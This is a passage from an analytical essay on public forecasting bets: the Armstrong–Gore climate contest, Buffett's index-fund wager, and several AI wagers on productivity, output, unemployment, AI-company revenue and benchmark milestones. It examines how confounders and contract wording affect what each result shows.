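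Shorter bets on the same trend were far more exposed to noise. A commenter on RealClimate recalls that Annan lost a £100 bet on whether any year from 2008 to 2011 would beat the 1998 record in one dataset, and says that Annan would have won if they had used another. Another bet was on whether 2015 would be warmer than 2008, and the starting year favoured the side expecting warming. CleanTechnica's *An Economist & A Climate Scientist Cashed In* (2016) points out that a strong La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, had made 2008 the coolest year since 2000.

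In 2007, Scott Armstrong, a marketing professor who studies forecasting, challenged Al Gore to a ten-year contest between climate forecasts and a forecast of no change. Gore declined. Armstrong kept score anyway, using satellite temperatures from 2008 to 2017 and assigning Gore a forecast of 3°C of warming per century. According to Fox News' *Al Gore would have lost global warming bet, academic says*, Armstrong later declared victory because the no-change forecast had been closer to the actual temperature in more months, although the warming forecast was closer in the last two years.

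Over the same ten years, the satellite data showed a warming trend of 4.48°C per century (HotWhopper, 2018), faster than the forecast Armstrong had assigned to Gore. "No change" could still win because of where the scorer drew the lines. Daily Kos' *Al Gore would have WON global warming bet math says* explains that Armstrong's chart holds the no-change line at the average temperature for the whole decade and starts the warming line from that same average in 2008. This makes the warming line too high for almost the whole decade.

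Suppose, for simplicity, that the temperature rises steadily over the decade, from 0.2°C below the decade's average to 0.2°C above it. The table gives the average error of each forecast.

| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| No change, held at the decade's average | 0.10°C |
| Warming of 0.3°C, starting at the decade's average | 0.15°C |
| Warming of 0.3°C, passing through the average at mid-decade | 0.025°C |
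| No change, held at the true starting temperature | 0.20°C |
| Warming of 0.3°C from the true starting temperature | 0.05°C |

Armstrong's method compares the first two rows, and the no-change forecast wins even though the world warmed by more than the warming forecast. If both lines start from the true temperature, the warming forecast has a quarter of the error. Giving Gore the wrong forecast also affected the result. Moyhu (2018), a climate blog, notes that the UN's climate panel had projected about 0.2°C per decade at the surface, not the 0.3°C that Armstrong used.

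Armstrong defended his approach in an email published by Econlib (2007), saying that the bet was about the size of the forecast errors, not their direction. That is a legitimate contest between forecasts, but Caplan calculated in Bet On It's *Climate Bet Details* that Armstrong would win even if 49% of the predicted warming took place. Scoring by error puts the threshold halfway between the two forecasts, which penalises the bolder one. If an AI optimist predicted growth of 10% a year and a sceptic predicted 2%, the sceptic would win at 5.9%, even though growth that fast would be extraordinary.

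The winner also depends on when the scoring stops and how often the forecasts are scored. RealClimate found that by early 2021 the warming forecast was ahead on yearly errors but still slightly behind on monthly ones. The trend is also a biased measure over so short a period, because the decade began in a La Niña and ended soon after a strong El Niño, which exaggerated the warming. Armstrong wrote in *A Friendly Bet on Global Warming* that natural variation had left him with somewhat less than a 70% chance of winning.

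### An index fund against hedge funds

Buffett's bet compared the returns of two investments over the ten years from the start of 2008 to the end of 2017, so that a general rise in share prices would not decide it. He backed a low-cost fund that tracked the S&P 500. Protégé Partners, an asset manager, picked five funds that each invested in many hedge funds. Both sides measured returns after fees.

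The index fund gained 125.8%, while Protégé's five funds gained about 36% on average (CNNMoney, 2018). The best of the five gained 87.7% (Conversable Economist, *Index Funds vs. Hedge Funds*, 2018), so Protégé would have lost even if it had bet on that fund alone.

Buffett argued that high fees would cancel out any gains from the managers' skill. In his 2017 letter, reproduced by Hedge Fund Alpha, he put the fixed fees at about 2.5% of assets a year. Adding them back would have raised the funds' average gain from 36% to about 75%, still well short of the index. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as poor investments, performance fees or the way hedge funds work.

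Hedge funds often hold positions meant to protect them when shares fall, so they tend to gain less when shares rise. The market's trend therefore only partly cancels out when the funds are compared with an index. Suppose the funds' investments capture half of any change in the index, and fees take 2.5 points a year. If the index is flat, the managers need to add 2.5 points a year through skill to match it. If the index rises by 8.5% a year, as it did, they need to add 6.75 points. Managers skilled enough to win the bet in a flat decade could therefore lose it badly when the market rises.

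The first years of the bet fit this pattern. In 2008 the index fell by 37%, more than any of the five funds, according to InvestorDaily's *Buffett wins 10-year bet with hedge funds*. Buffett took the lead only in the fifth year, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Warren Buffett wins million dollar long bet*, so Protégé would have won a four-year bet. A bettor who wanted to test only skill and fees could compare the hedge funds with a mix of shares and cash that moves with the market about as much as the funds do.

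### American productivity in the 2020s

One unfinished wager about AI uses a measure with a long earlier history. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford who studies AI, bet the economist Robert Gordon that American productivity growth would speed up. The bet is for only $400, and Brynjolfsson calls it "more of a reputational bet" in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). He wins if output per hour in private nonfarm business grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029.

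In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, geekway recounts Gordon's point that productivity had grown by only 1.1% a year in the 2010s. Brynjolfsson argued that AI would affect almost every industry, after a slow start in which firms spent heavily on reorganising themselves. The wager's 1.8% threshold looks ambitious against the 2010s, but it is below the 2.2% average since 1947, so Gordon needed productivity growth to stay below its long-run rate for a decade.

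Official forecasts differ almost as widely. The Congressional Budget Office has projected labour productivity growth of 1.4% a year, while a White House budget assumed 2.9%, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. Forecasting productivity growth from past growth doesn't work well either. When the Economic Policy Institute's *It makes no sense to 'nowcast' productivity growth* used each ten-year average to predict the following five years, the typical error was 0.87 percentage points. If those errors follow a bell curve, someone who expected 1.1% growth should still have put the chance of a five-year average above 1.8% at about one in four, without any allowance for AI.

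Brynjolfsson is now well ahead. Productivity grew by 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). He needs growth of only about 0.8% a year from here to pass 1.8% for the decade that began at the end of 2019. He would win even if growth in the decade's last three years only matched that of the 2010s, when Gordon's pessimism was justified. The 14 forecasters who answered the question in Metaculus' *Long Bets series* gave him a 66% chance, which seems low given how little growth he still needs.

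It is much less clear that AI put him there. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argues in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that employers kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 and then let their workforces shrink relative to output. That would raise output per hour without any new technology. Output growth had barely changed from its pace in 2013 to 2019, while growth in labour had slowed by about 1.3 points a year.

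Luck then compares industries and finds that those that had kept the most surplus workers later cut back the most. None of his six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries cut back or where productivity sped up. Another adjustment, which removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder, leaves productivity growth of 0.07% in the year to early 2026, compared with about 2.5% for ordinary labour productivity.

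This is good evidence against a large AI effect in the early part of the bet, but Luck's detailed industry data end in 2024. In a Financial Times article that Fortune (2026) quoted in February, Brynjolfsson wrote that the economy was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", though he wanted to see several more periods of strong growth before calling it a trend. Productivity then grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, with output up sharply and hours unchanged. That looks more like a technology boom than the pattern Luck describes for the earlier years, but one quarter is very little evidence. Syverson (2026), who worked with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock to develop the idea of a slow start followed by a surge, wrote in August that it was not yet possible to tell from the data whether AI had raised productivity across the economy.

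Statistical revisions could matter too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate for that quarter was 3.6%. In March 2026 the bureau lowered its figures for hours worked, which helped raise average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. The bettors might need to specify which edition of the data counts if the result is close.

A recession or a long run of weak hiring could still raise or lower the average, depending on whether firms cut output or hours faster. But the growth already recorded is now the biggest confounder, because Brynjolfsson could win even if AI adds almost nothing more. Two people who wanted to bet today on AI's effect would do better to measure growth from 2027, or to adapt Luck's comparison and bet on whether productivity grows faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in the rest.

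## Wagers on growth, jobs and AI revenue

Brynjolfsson can win his productivity bet through ordinary growth alone. Most newer wagers on AI require economic changes that have rarely or never happened in peacetime, so winning them by trend alone is almost impossible. The main remaining threats to a fair result are recessions, wars and badly worded clauses.

### American output per person, to the end of 2033

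The economist Benjamin Moll proposed the $300,000 bet of August 2026 in a post on X, and the two sides agreed terms within two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out three contracts. The philosopher William MacAskill stakes $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each stake $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. Each contract has odds of 4 to 1, which implies a 20% probability of fast growth, or about 3% for each year the bet runs.

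MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real gross domestic product (GDP, the economy's total output after inflation) per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. US output per person normally grows by about 2% a year, so the background trend contributes very little towards the 15%. War is a more serious confounder. US output grew by 18.9% in 1942, during mobilisation for the Second World War, while the population grew by only about 1%. On annual figures, that growth would have won the bet for MacAskill's side without any contribution from AI.

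The peak rule deals with recessions. Suppose output per person follows this invented path:

| First quarter of | Output per person | Growth over the year | Compared with the earlier peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 100 | | |
| 2030 | 84 | −16% | −16% |
| 2031 | 99 | +18% | −1% |
| 2032 | 117 | +18% | +17% |

A bet on plain yearly growth would have paid MacAskill's side in 2031. Under the peak rule they have to wait for 2032.

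The rule tests for explosive growth, so the sceptics, Moll and Ho, would also win after a wide range of slower transformations. Steady growth of 10% a year would nearly double output per person in seven years, and growth of 14% would raise it to two and a half times its starting level. Almost anyone would call either result a transformed economy, but Moll and Ho would win in both cases.

Because of this, the price of a bet can differ from the chance of transformative AI it implies. Suppose a bettor thinks a qualifying quarter has a 50% chance of happening with transformative AI and a 1% chance without it. At a price of 20%, betting on fast growth breaks even for him if he puts the chance of transformative AI by 2033 at 39%. On the same assumptions, an onlooker who initially puts that chance at 20% should raise it to 93% if the threshold is reached and lower it to 11% if it isn't.

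Under a further clause, which the parties added the day after the original proposal, "per capita" counts only human beings. The clause matters because the number of AI systems could grow much faster than any human population. If output doubled while official statisticians began to count one AI system as a resident for every person, output per resident would not change, but the contract would still record a doubling. The parties did not address a fall in the number of people. If the population shrank by 13% and output stayed level, output per person would rise by 15%, though few disasters would shrink the population without also reducing output.

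The data clauses are unusually careful. The bet settles as soon as any release from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis shows a qualifying quarter. If the figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate of that quarter. Nothing published after settlement can reopen the bet. This gives the fast-growth side a small advantage, since it needs only one qualifying release. It would win on a first estimate of 15.6% even if the bureau later cut the figure to 14%. But revisions that large would be unusual. The large upward revision to productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 added only about 0.3% to the level of output per hour.

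The parties index the payments to consumer prices, while the criterion uses the GDP deflator, a broader price index. They have put nothing in escrow and rely on reputation. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. How much that donation is worth to MacAskill depends on whether such a charity can still do anything useful once output is growing at 15% a year.

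None of the money has come close to changing hands. Business output grew at an annual rate of about 4.9% in the third quarter, and even a full year at that pace would produce only about a third of the growth needed for a payout. Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that this was a real disagreement, with neither side bluffing, and that he would back Moll.

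### World output, up or down, by 2044

Karnofsky wins $5,000 from Caplan if, in any year up to 2044, the world's real output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The stakes imply a probability of 1,000/6,000, or 16.7%, for a change that large.

Quadrupling in 20 years takes growth of 4^(1/20) − 1, or 7.2% a year. At a trend of 3%, the world would reach only 1.81 times its 2024 level in that time, and would take 47 years to quadruple. Even at 5% it would reach only 2.65 times that level in 20 years, so an ordinary boom can't close the gap. Caplan reports that Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

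The target is a level with a fixed deadline, so the growth needed to reach it depends heavily on when AI's effects begin. The table assumes 3% growth until then.

| Ordinary growth lasts until | World output by then (2024 = 1) | Yearly growth needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.00 | 7.2% |
| 2026 | 1.06 | 7.7% |
| 2034 | 1.34 | 11.5% |
| 2039 | 1.56 | 20.8% |

The second row is roughly where the bet stands now. The last row shows that Karnofsky could be right about AI, with growth of 15% a year from 2040, and still lose. But unlike Moll's contract, the bet covers intermediate growth rates. At 10% a year, the world economy quadruples in under 15 years without any year meeting MacAskill's 15% condition.

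The criterion also counts an economic collapse as a win for Karnofsky, because he expects AI to have a dramatic effect but is unsure whether it will be good. A bet on growth alone would pay the sceptic if AI wrecked the economy, which seems perverse. But the contract doesn't specify a cause, so Karnofsky would also win if a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic caused the collapse.

Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving in time. If it arrives, output quadruples in 40% of cases and halves in 10%. If it doesn't, some other catastrophe halves output in 2% of cases. Karnofsky then has an 11.6% chance of winning, and only about one win in seven has nothing to do with AI. If he wins because output halves, however, the chance that AI was not involved is 44%. A win through collapse is therefore much weaker evidence of transformative AI than a win through growth,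 and an onlooker should treat the two as separate wagers with a shared stake.

The collapse condition also gets harder to meet each year, because it is measured against the 2024 level. After ten years of 3% growth, output would have to fall by 63%. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated first, the payment is void, although a backup judge would still name a winner. A disaster that halves world output might well kill one of them, so the contract is least likely to pay out in some of the outcomes it was written to cover.

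Caplan is the judge. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it "plausible" that output crossed either line "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Caplan has promised to count production that official statistics might leave out, such as autonomous AI systems building things in outer space that no human buys. This guards well against the hidden-effect error, in a way that a bet tied to a government series can't easily copy. But it also means that Caplan decides whether he himself owes $5,000, and he chose the backup judges.

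The word "plausible" partly makes up for this. A reader joked that output might end at 3.99 times its 2024 level. World output is hard to measure to within a few per cent, so at 3.99 it would be plausible that the true figure was above 4, and Caplan ought to pay. He also has a betting record to protect, which is worth more to him than the stake. The arrangement probably works for these two people, but it is a poor model for bets between strangers.

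The contract doesn't specify whether to combine countries' output at market exchange rates or after correcting for local prices. The second method gives more weight to poorer countries, which tend to grow faster. It might add half a percentage point to yearly growth, or about a tenth to the level of output after 20 years, which is small compared with a fourfold rise.

### Seventeen ways for the economy to stay normal

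In February 2026 Freddie deBoer, a writer who doubts that AI will change very much, offered a much shorter-term bet to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. DeBoer would bet $5,000 that the American economy would still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. He defined normal by 17 conditions and would lose if any failed. At even stakes, the implied probability that all 17 hold is 50%.

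The page *Will the US economy still be "normal"* on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a price for each condition. All changes are measured from February 2026.

| Condition | Price |
|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, below 0.60 | 92% |
| Median real wage in computing and mathematical jobs down by no more than 60% | 92% |
| Five largest companies at most 65% of the S&P 500 | 91% |
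| Inflation averages between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| Unemployment at most 18% | 89% |
| Median household income down by no more than 40% relative to the mean | 89% |
| Median Fortune 500 profit margin between 2% and 35% | 88% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 in the labour force | 87% |
| S&P 500 between −60% and +225% | 87% |
| Professional and business services jobs down by no more than 35% | 87% |
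| Richest 0.1% hold less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Graduates' wage premium at least 30% | 87% |
| Real GDP between −30% and +35% | 86% |
| Jobs in software, accounting, law, consulting and writing down by no more than 45% | 85% |
| Top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Productivity growth at most 8% in any year and 20% over three | 78% |
| No single occupational category loses half its jobs | 71% |

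Each band is wide, but deBoer needs all 17 conditions to hold. The prices limit the chance of that but don't determine it. The chance is at most 71%, the price of the least likely condition, and it is highest when the failures overlap. The lower limit is zero, because the separate chances of failure add up to 230%, which is more than enough for at least one condition to always fail. If the conditions were independent, the chance would be the product of the prices, 8%.

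Traders in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put the actual figure at 61%. This is close to the upper limit, so they seem to expect the conditions to fail together. The two sets of prices date from different times, but taken at face value they imply that when any condition fails, about six do, as would happen in an AI boom or a depression. The 17 conditions therefore measure only a handful of scenarios.

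Most of the individual prices are probably too low. Under the earlier assumptions about share prices, the index would leave its band within three years about 0.03% of the time without AI and 9% of the time with it, even if AI's effect began on the first day. The market's price implies a 13% chance. Discounting at 5% a year would by itself lower the price of a certain payout in three years to 86%, and play-money traders also have other uses for their balances. One commenter thought that no condition had more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, except perhaps the one about occupations.

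The limits become useful with more realistic figures. If 16 of the conditions each have a 99% chance and the one about occupations has a 90% chance, the chance that all 17 hold is between 74% and 90%, or 77% if they are independent. The 16 nearly certain conditions can therefore lower deBoer's chance of winning by up to 16 percentage points.

The condition on occupations is the biggest problem for him. He wrote that no single "BLS occupational category" would lose half its jobs, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorts jobs at several levels. It has 23 major groups, the smallest with about a million workers, and more than 800 detailed occupations. Suppose each category has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half its jobs in three years, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one does so is then 2% with 23 groups and 55% with 800 occupations.

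In *AI and the Economy*, Kling thought deBoer had been rash, because he could lose the whole bet if one small sub-category shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Commenters on Manifold disagreed about which level of category deBoer meant, and one said that AI already threatens interpreters and translators. If the market prices are consistent, this condition fails, alone or with others, in about three-quarters of the cases where deBoer loses. Limiting the condition to categories with at least a million workers would have fixed the problem.

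The bands also allow some very large changes. GDP could grow by 10% a year for three years without breaking its condition, and a commenter on Manifold complained that growth just inside the limit would support Alexander's view even though deBoer would be paid. The productivity condition is tighter, but its limit of 20% over three years still allows 6.3% a year, nearly three times the average since 2019. DeBoer told Kling in a reply that he had struggled to find thresholds that would not make him lose because of a catastrophe unrelated to AI. He set the unemployment limit at 18% because unemployment had reached about 15% only a few years earlier, in the pandemic.

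Many of the figures also come out late. Estimates of household income appear about nine months after the year they describe, so the latest ones available on 14 February 2029 will be for 2027. If the bettors had settled on that day, as deBoer proposed, part of his three-year bet would have covered less than two years.

Alexander didn't take the offer. In his reply, quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026), he said his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and he thought effects this large might take a few years more. He told deBoer, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." DeBoer regarded this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one, according to an interview summary in TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026).

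That seems unfair to Alexander, whose published forecasts fit the later date. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 25% chance that it will then take less than three years to actually do half of them. Multiplying the two gives about 6%, and part of that would fall after February 2029. Some of deBoer's conditions could break long before AI did half of all knowledge work, but these numbers wouldn't make an even-money bet on 2029 attractive. People who say that most office jobs will go within two years have less of an excuse for refusing such a bet.

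Kling's forecast depended heavily on the wager's end date. He gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning over three years, but expected many or all of the benchmarks to fall within six or eight years.

"The same bet for 2036" would have been a bad bet, however, because deBoer chose his bands for three years. Over ten years, GDP growth of just over 3% a year would push output past the 35% limit. The share index's 258% gain in the ten years to January 2026 would have broken its +225% band with no transformation of the economy. The two men would have had to widen every condition that has a trend and agree on the trends. The offer never became a bet. None of the headline conditions looks close to breaking. HRD America reported unemployment of 4.0% for November 2026.

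### Unemployment in 2027

Vasco Grilo, who had already bet against extinction, also bets against sudden job losses. In a comment on a post about another wager, he offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines or high unemployment, and said his median forecast for the US unemployment rate in 2027 was about 4%. David Manheim, a forecaster with a strong record in the Good Judgment project, replied that his own median was above 6%.

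*I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025) gives the terms of a bet that Grilo and Manheim agreed in May 2025. If the average of the 12 monthly unemployment rates for 2027 is above 8%, Grilo donates $2,000 to an organisation that Manheim chooses. Otherwise, Manheim donates $1,000 to one that Grilo chooses. These stakes imply a one-in-three probability that the average will be above 8%.

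Manheim had first suggested betting that the unemployment rate would pass 8% before the end of 2027. One bad month could settle that bet. A full-year average is much harder to raise. In 2020 the monthly rate peaked at nearly 15%, but the average for the year was 8.1%. If unemployment rose steadily through 2027 from its present 4%, it would have to reach about 12% in December for the year's average to reach 8%.

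Unemployment was above 8% in eight of the 78 years from 1948 to 2025, by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual averages, and AI caused none of those cases. That is about one year in ten, which is a generous baseline for this bet because the rate was already above 6% at the start of seven of those eight years. In the other year, 2020, it started at around 4% and rose because of the pandemic. The bet does not look good for Manheim now, although the year it covers hasn't started.

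A win for him would also be weak evidence about AI. He expected high unemployment partly because he thinks AI will advance quickly, and partly because he was pessimistic about American economic policy and saw a rising chance of a recession. He thought the economy had stalled and that AI companies were hiding this in the stock market. He expects those companies to displace workers if they keep doing well, and a crash and a wider setback if they don't.

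On that account, unemployment rises whether AI succeeds or fails. Suppose Manheim puts the chance of average unemployment above 8% at 40% if AI succeeds and 30% if it fails. The likelihood ratio is 1.33, so someone who gave AI a 20% chance of success should raise that to 25% if Manheim wins. Grilo, who mostly thinks of AI as a normal technology, would have lost money because of a business cycle.

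AGI could also arrive without raising unemployment. The commenter Thomas Kwa expected that any AGI strong enough to displace so many workers would also create an economic upswing in which they found other work. He sided with Grilo for 2027 and thought 2029 "could be a different story", but declined when Grilo offered him the same odds for that year.

Manheim said the odds were close to fair by his own estimate and gave him no large edge. He wanted his pessimism on the record, and the money would be worth more to him if he turned out to be right. Dan Keys objected that onlookers learn much less when people accept roughly neutral odds in order to have a bet, because the odds no longer show where the two sides differ. Kwa agreed and thought odds of 3 to 1 or better for Manheim would have been closer to the midpoint between the two sides. The implied probability of one in three is therefore roughly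 Manheim's own estimate, and Grilo's was probably well below it.

The contract relies on the rate "as reported by" FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and doesn't cover what happens if the series stops. When a commenter asked about this, Grilo replied that they could use a similar source. Manheim then said the government might change or halt the figures for political reasons, in which case he would want an arbiter or a cancellation. Grilo agreed in principle, provided they both thought the change was significant. Moll's contract does provide for an arbiter, although the parties have yet to choose one.

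### A crash measured in revenue

In the fifth wager, the person who expects upheaval expects it in the AI industry itself. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, an implied probability of 16.7%. Remmelt wins if at least two of three things happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
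- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Remmelt put his chance of winning at about a quarter, which gave him an expected gain of $2,500. Marcus put Remmelt's chance at 4%, which gave Marcus an expected gain of $3,800. Remmelt soon lowered his estimate to one in eight, which meant an expected loss of $1,250, but he kept to the bet.

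Remmelt and Marcus settled on revenue as a compromise. Remmelt first suggested measures of investment, such as a fall in venture-capital deals for AI or an Anthropic valuation below $30 billion, but Marcus wanted to avoid anything that interest rates, tariffs or the broad market could move. A company could also cross a threshold on the amount invested by raising a small extra round for no particular reason. Remmelt worried that Anthropic's executives would refuse to sell shares at a lower valuation until they had no choice, much as homeowners hold on to a house in a downturn. They also considered the share of AI companies in the start-up programme Y Combinator, but couldn't agree on whether it would turn before or after the rest of the market.

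Using revenue removes most of those confounders. The sell-off in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 did not affect the bet, whatever caused it. Because the bet requires two of the three conditions, trouble at one company can't decide the result alone, although Marcus still thought that fraud or internal turmoil would be the most likely way for him to lose.

The drawback was that the bet no longer measured what Remmelt expected. He thought a crash was likely by 2029 and would most plausibly hit investment, while subscription revenue might hold up. The bet, however, is on revenue and ends in 2026. When a reader asked how his forecast could meet the criteria at all, Remmelt admitted that they were "rather indirect". He reasoned that heavy losses would drive investors away, companies would then build fewer data centres, and Nvidia's sales would fall. Each step takes time, and the contract covers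 only the last one.

Remmelt has almost certainly lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company expected to end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion. Anthropic said its annualized revenue had passed $5 billion by August 2025. At those rates, each company would pass its 2026 threshold in about a month. Nvidia reported $51.2 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2025, which would have to fall by 83% to drop below its threshold.

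The first two conditions were therefore settled long before the deadline. A company's revenue for the year only accumulates, so it cannot fall back below the threshold once it has passed it. If every customer of OpenAI and Anthropic had left in June 2026, both companies would still have exceeded their thresholds for the year. The bettors could have avoided this by comparing each company's revenue in the last quarter with that of the same quarter a year before.

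Marcus's win is evidence that AI products have paying customers, which the two men hardly disputed. It is much weaker evidence about transformative AI, since both expected gradual progress. A reader of *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the general point that AI with narrow abilities can also earn a lot of money, and that nobody can extrapolate a few years of revenue growth indefinitely.

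### How well they separate AI from everything else

| Wager | Implied probability | Expected on trend | Condition | How the wrong side could win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US output per person, to 2033 | 20% | About 2% in a year | 15% above the earlier peak | War production, or AI growth that stops at 14% |
| World output, to 2044 | 17% | 1.8 times the 2024 level | Four times, or half | A catastrophe unrelated to AI |
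| DeBoer's 17 conditions, 2029 | 50% | All hold, if categories are broad | One fails | A small occupation halves |
| US unemployment, 2027 | 33% | About 4% | Average above 8% | An ordinary recession |
| AI revenue, to 2026 | 17% | Far above all three lines | Two of three fall below | Investors leave and subscribers stay |

Moll's contract is the best at excluding background trends. If MacAskill's side wins in peacetime, very few people will look for an explanation other than AI. The upper half of Karnofsky's bet is nearly as good and allows for slower growth, but it takes longer to settle and its judge has a stake in the outcome. The drawback of excluding background trends this way is that, in both bets, the sceptics can keep winning while AI changes a great deal, so their wins are much weaker evidence than the other side's.

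DeBoer's offer would be a reasonable three-year bet if its occupational condition were fixed, though a depression could still make the result misleading. The revenue bet's terms excluded so much market noise that they also excluded the crash Remmelt had in mind.

The unemployment bet is the weakest of the five as a test of AI, and probably the easiest to improve. Unemployment also rises in an ordinary recession, but output falls then, whereas it should keep growing if AI is replacing workers on a large scale. Manheim and Grilo could have required both average unemployment above 8% and output above its previous peak. However, 2012 would have met both conditions, because unemployment still averaged 8.1% three years into a slow recovery and output had already passed its old peak. It would be better to require output at least 5% above the peak.

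## Wagers on AI passing tests and completing tasks

Recessions and wars have little effect on a bet about whether AI will pass a test. The background trend in such a bet is the steady improvement of AI itself, so if AI passes about when expected from that trend, the result is weak evidence about whether AI will become transformative in the long run.

### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong gave a chance of more than 30% that AI was three to seven years away from extremely dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu replied in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offering to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven milestones would be met by a deadline. The odds were even for 1 January 2026 and 3 to 1 in their favour for 1 January 2030. Tomás B. took the first bet, with $500 on each side, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, staking $1,500 against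 their $500. These odds implied a 50% probability that at least two milestones would be met by the first deadline and a 75% probability by the second.

The table sets each milestone beside Barnett's later opinion of it.

| Milestone | Barnett's later opinion |
|---|---|
| Above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
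| One training run that uses 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of computing | The computing used was doubling every six months, which was fast enough |
| Above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| Above 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass its checks |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had been led to believe |
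| A robot that reliably unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed | He still thought he had been right |
| A Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

The MATH result came within three months. In June 2022 Google's model Minerva scored just over 50%, up from the previous record of 6.9%. Barnett then downloaded the problems and read them. He had relied on others, including the researchers who compiled the problems, who described them as difficult, but he found that a large share were simple exercises. The 6.9% had come from GPT-2, an old and small model, after extra training on mathematics. The researchers had not given any larger model that training, so the low score no longer surprised him. He lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, which happen to be the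 exact break-even points. Because he had learned more about the test than about AI, he moved his median date for AGI forward by only a few years.

Barnett judged the whole list more harshly. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he wrote that extrapolating past trends would have shown that they should expect to lose unless progress slowed a lot. The check was simple for the condition on computing. If the largest training run doubles every six months, it grows 128-fold in three and a half years, which Barnett found would easily pass the threshold. He was surprised that so few people had wanted to bet against him.

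Some of those who declined had a good reason. A critic pointed out that the original post put the chance of AGI at just over 30%, whereas anyone who took the 2030 bet needed to be at least 75% sure of winning. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so someone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. That is true, but the higher chance could still be below 75%, so the low number of takers was poor evidence that people with short timelines were insincere.

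Barnett conceded both bets in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, although neither deadline had passed and it wasn't clear that AI had reached any two of the milestones. GPT-4 had averaged about 86% on MMLU, for example, but the bet required 80% in every subject. They would have lost anyway, because AI had passed the mathematics tests by the end of 2025, though the dishwashing robot and Tesla milestones had still not been reached.

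### What the loss did to Barnett's forecast

A commenter argued that losing this early should persuade Barnett of the view he had bet against. Barnett disagreed. His median date for AI that would do very well in college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years, and his median for AI that would radically change the human condition from about 2070 to 2047. The milestones explain little of the second shift, which Barnett's *Updating my AI timelines* (2022) attributes mainly to his own use of ChatGPT, a forecasting model he had built, the prospect of much larger training budgets, and a new estimate that regulation would delay AI by three to ten years instead of twenty.

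Losing the 2030 bet should not have changed his forecast much, even on his original numbers. When he made the bet, he thought he would more likely than not lose it. Suppose he also gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2040. Even if the milestones were certain to be met in cases where it arrives, they would have to be met in at least 44% of cases where it doesn't for his overall chance of losing to exceed 50%. The likelihood ratio is then at most 2.25, so losing should have raised his 10% to no more than 20%.

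He and Besiroglu had chosen tests because people who disagreed about everything else could accept them. Some people expect AI to have almost no economic effect until shortly before it transforms the world. They couldn't expect to win a bet on growth or revenue until it was too late, but they would still expect AI to do well on tests before then. But Barnett saw "a huge gap" between good test scores and a large effect on the economy. His disagreement with the optimists was mostly about that gap, which the bet didn't measure.

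Test wagers have their own confounders. One reader who offered to take the 2030 bet wanted to cancel it if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down. Another asked whether OpenAI had already done so by spending months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it, and the first reader was unsure.

### A gold medal in mathematics

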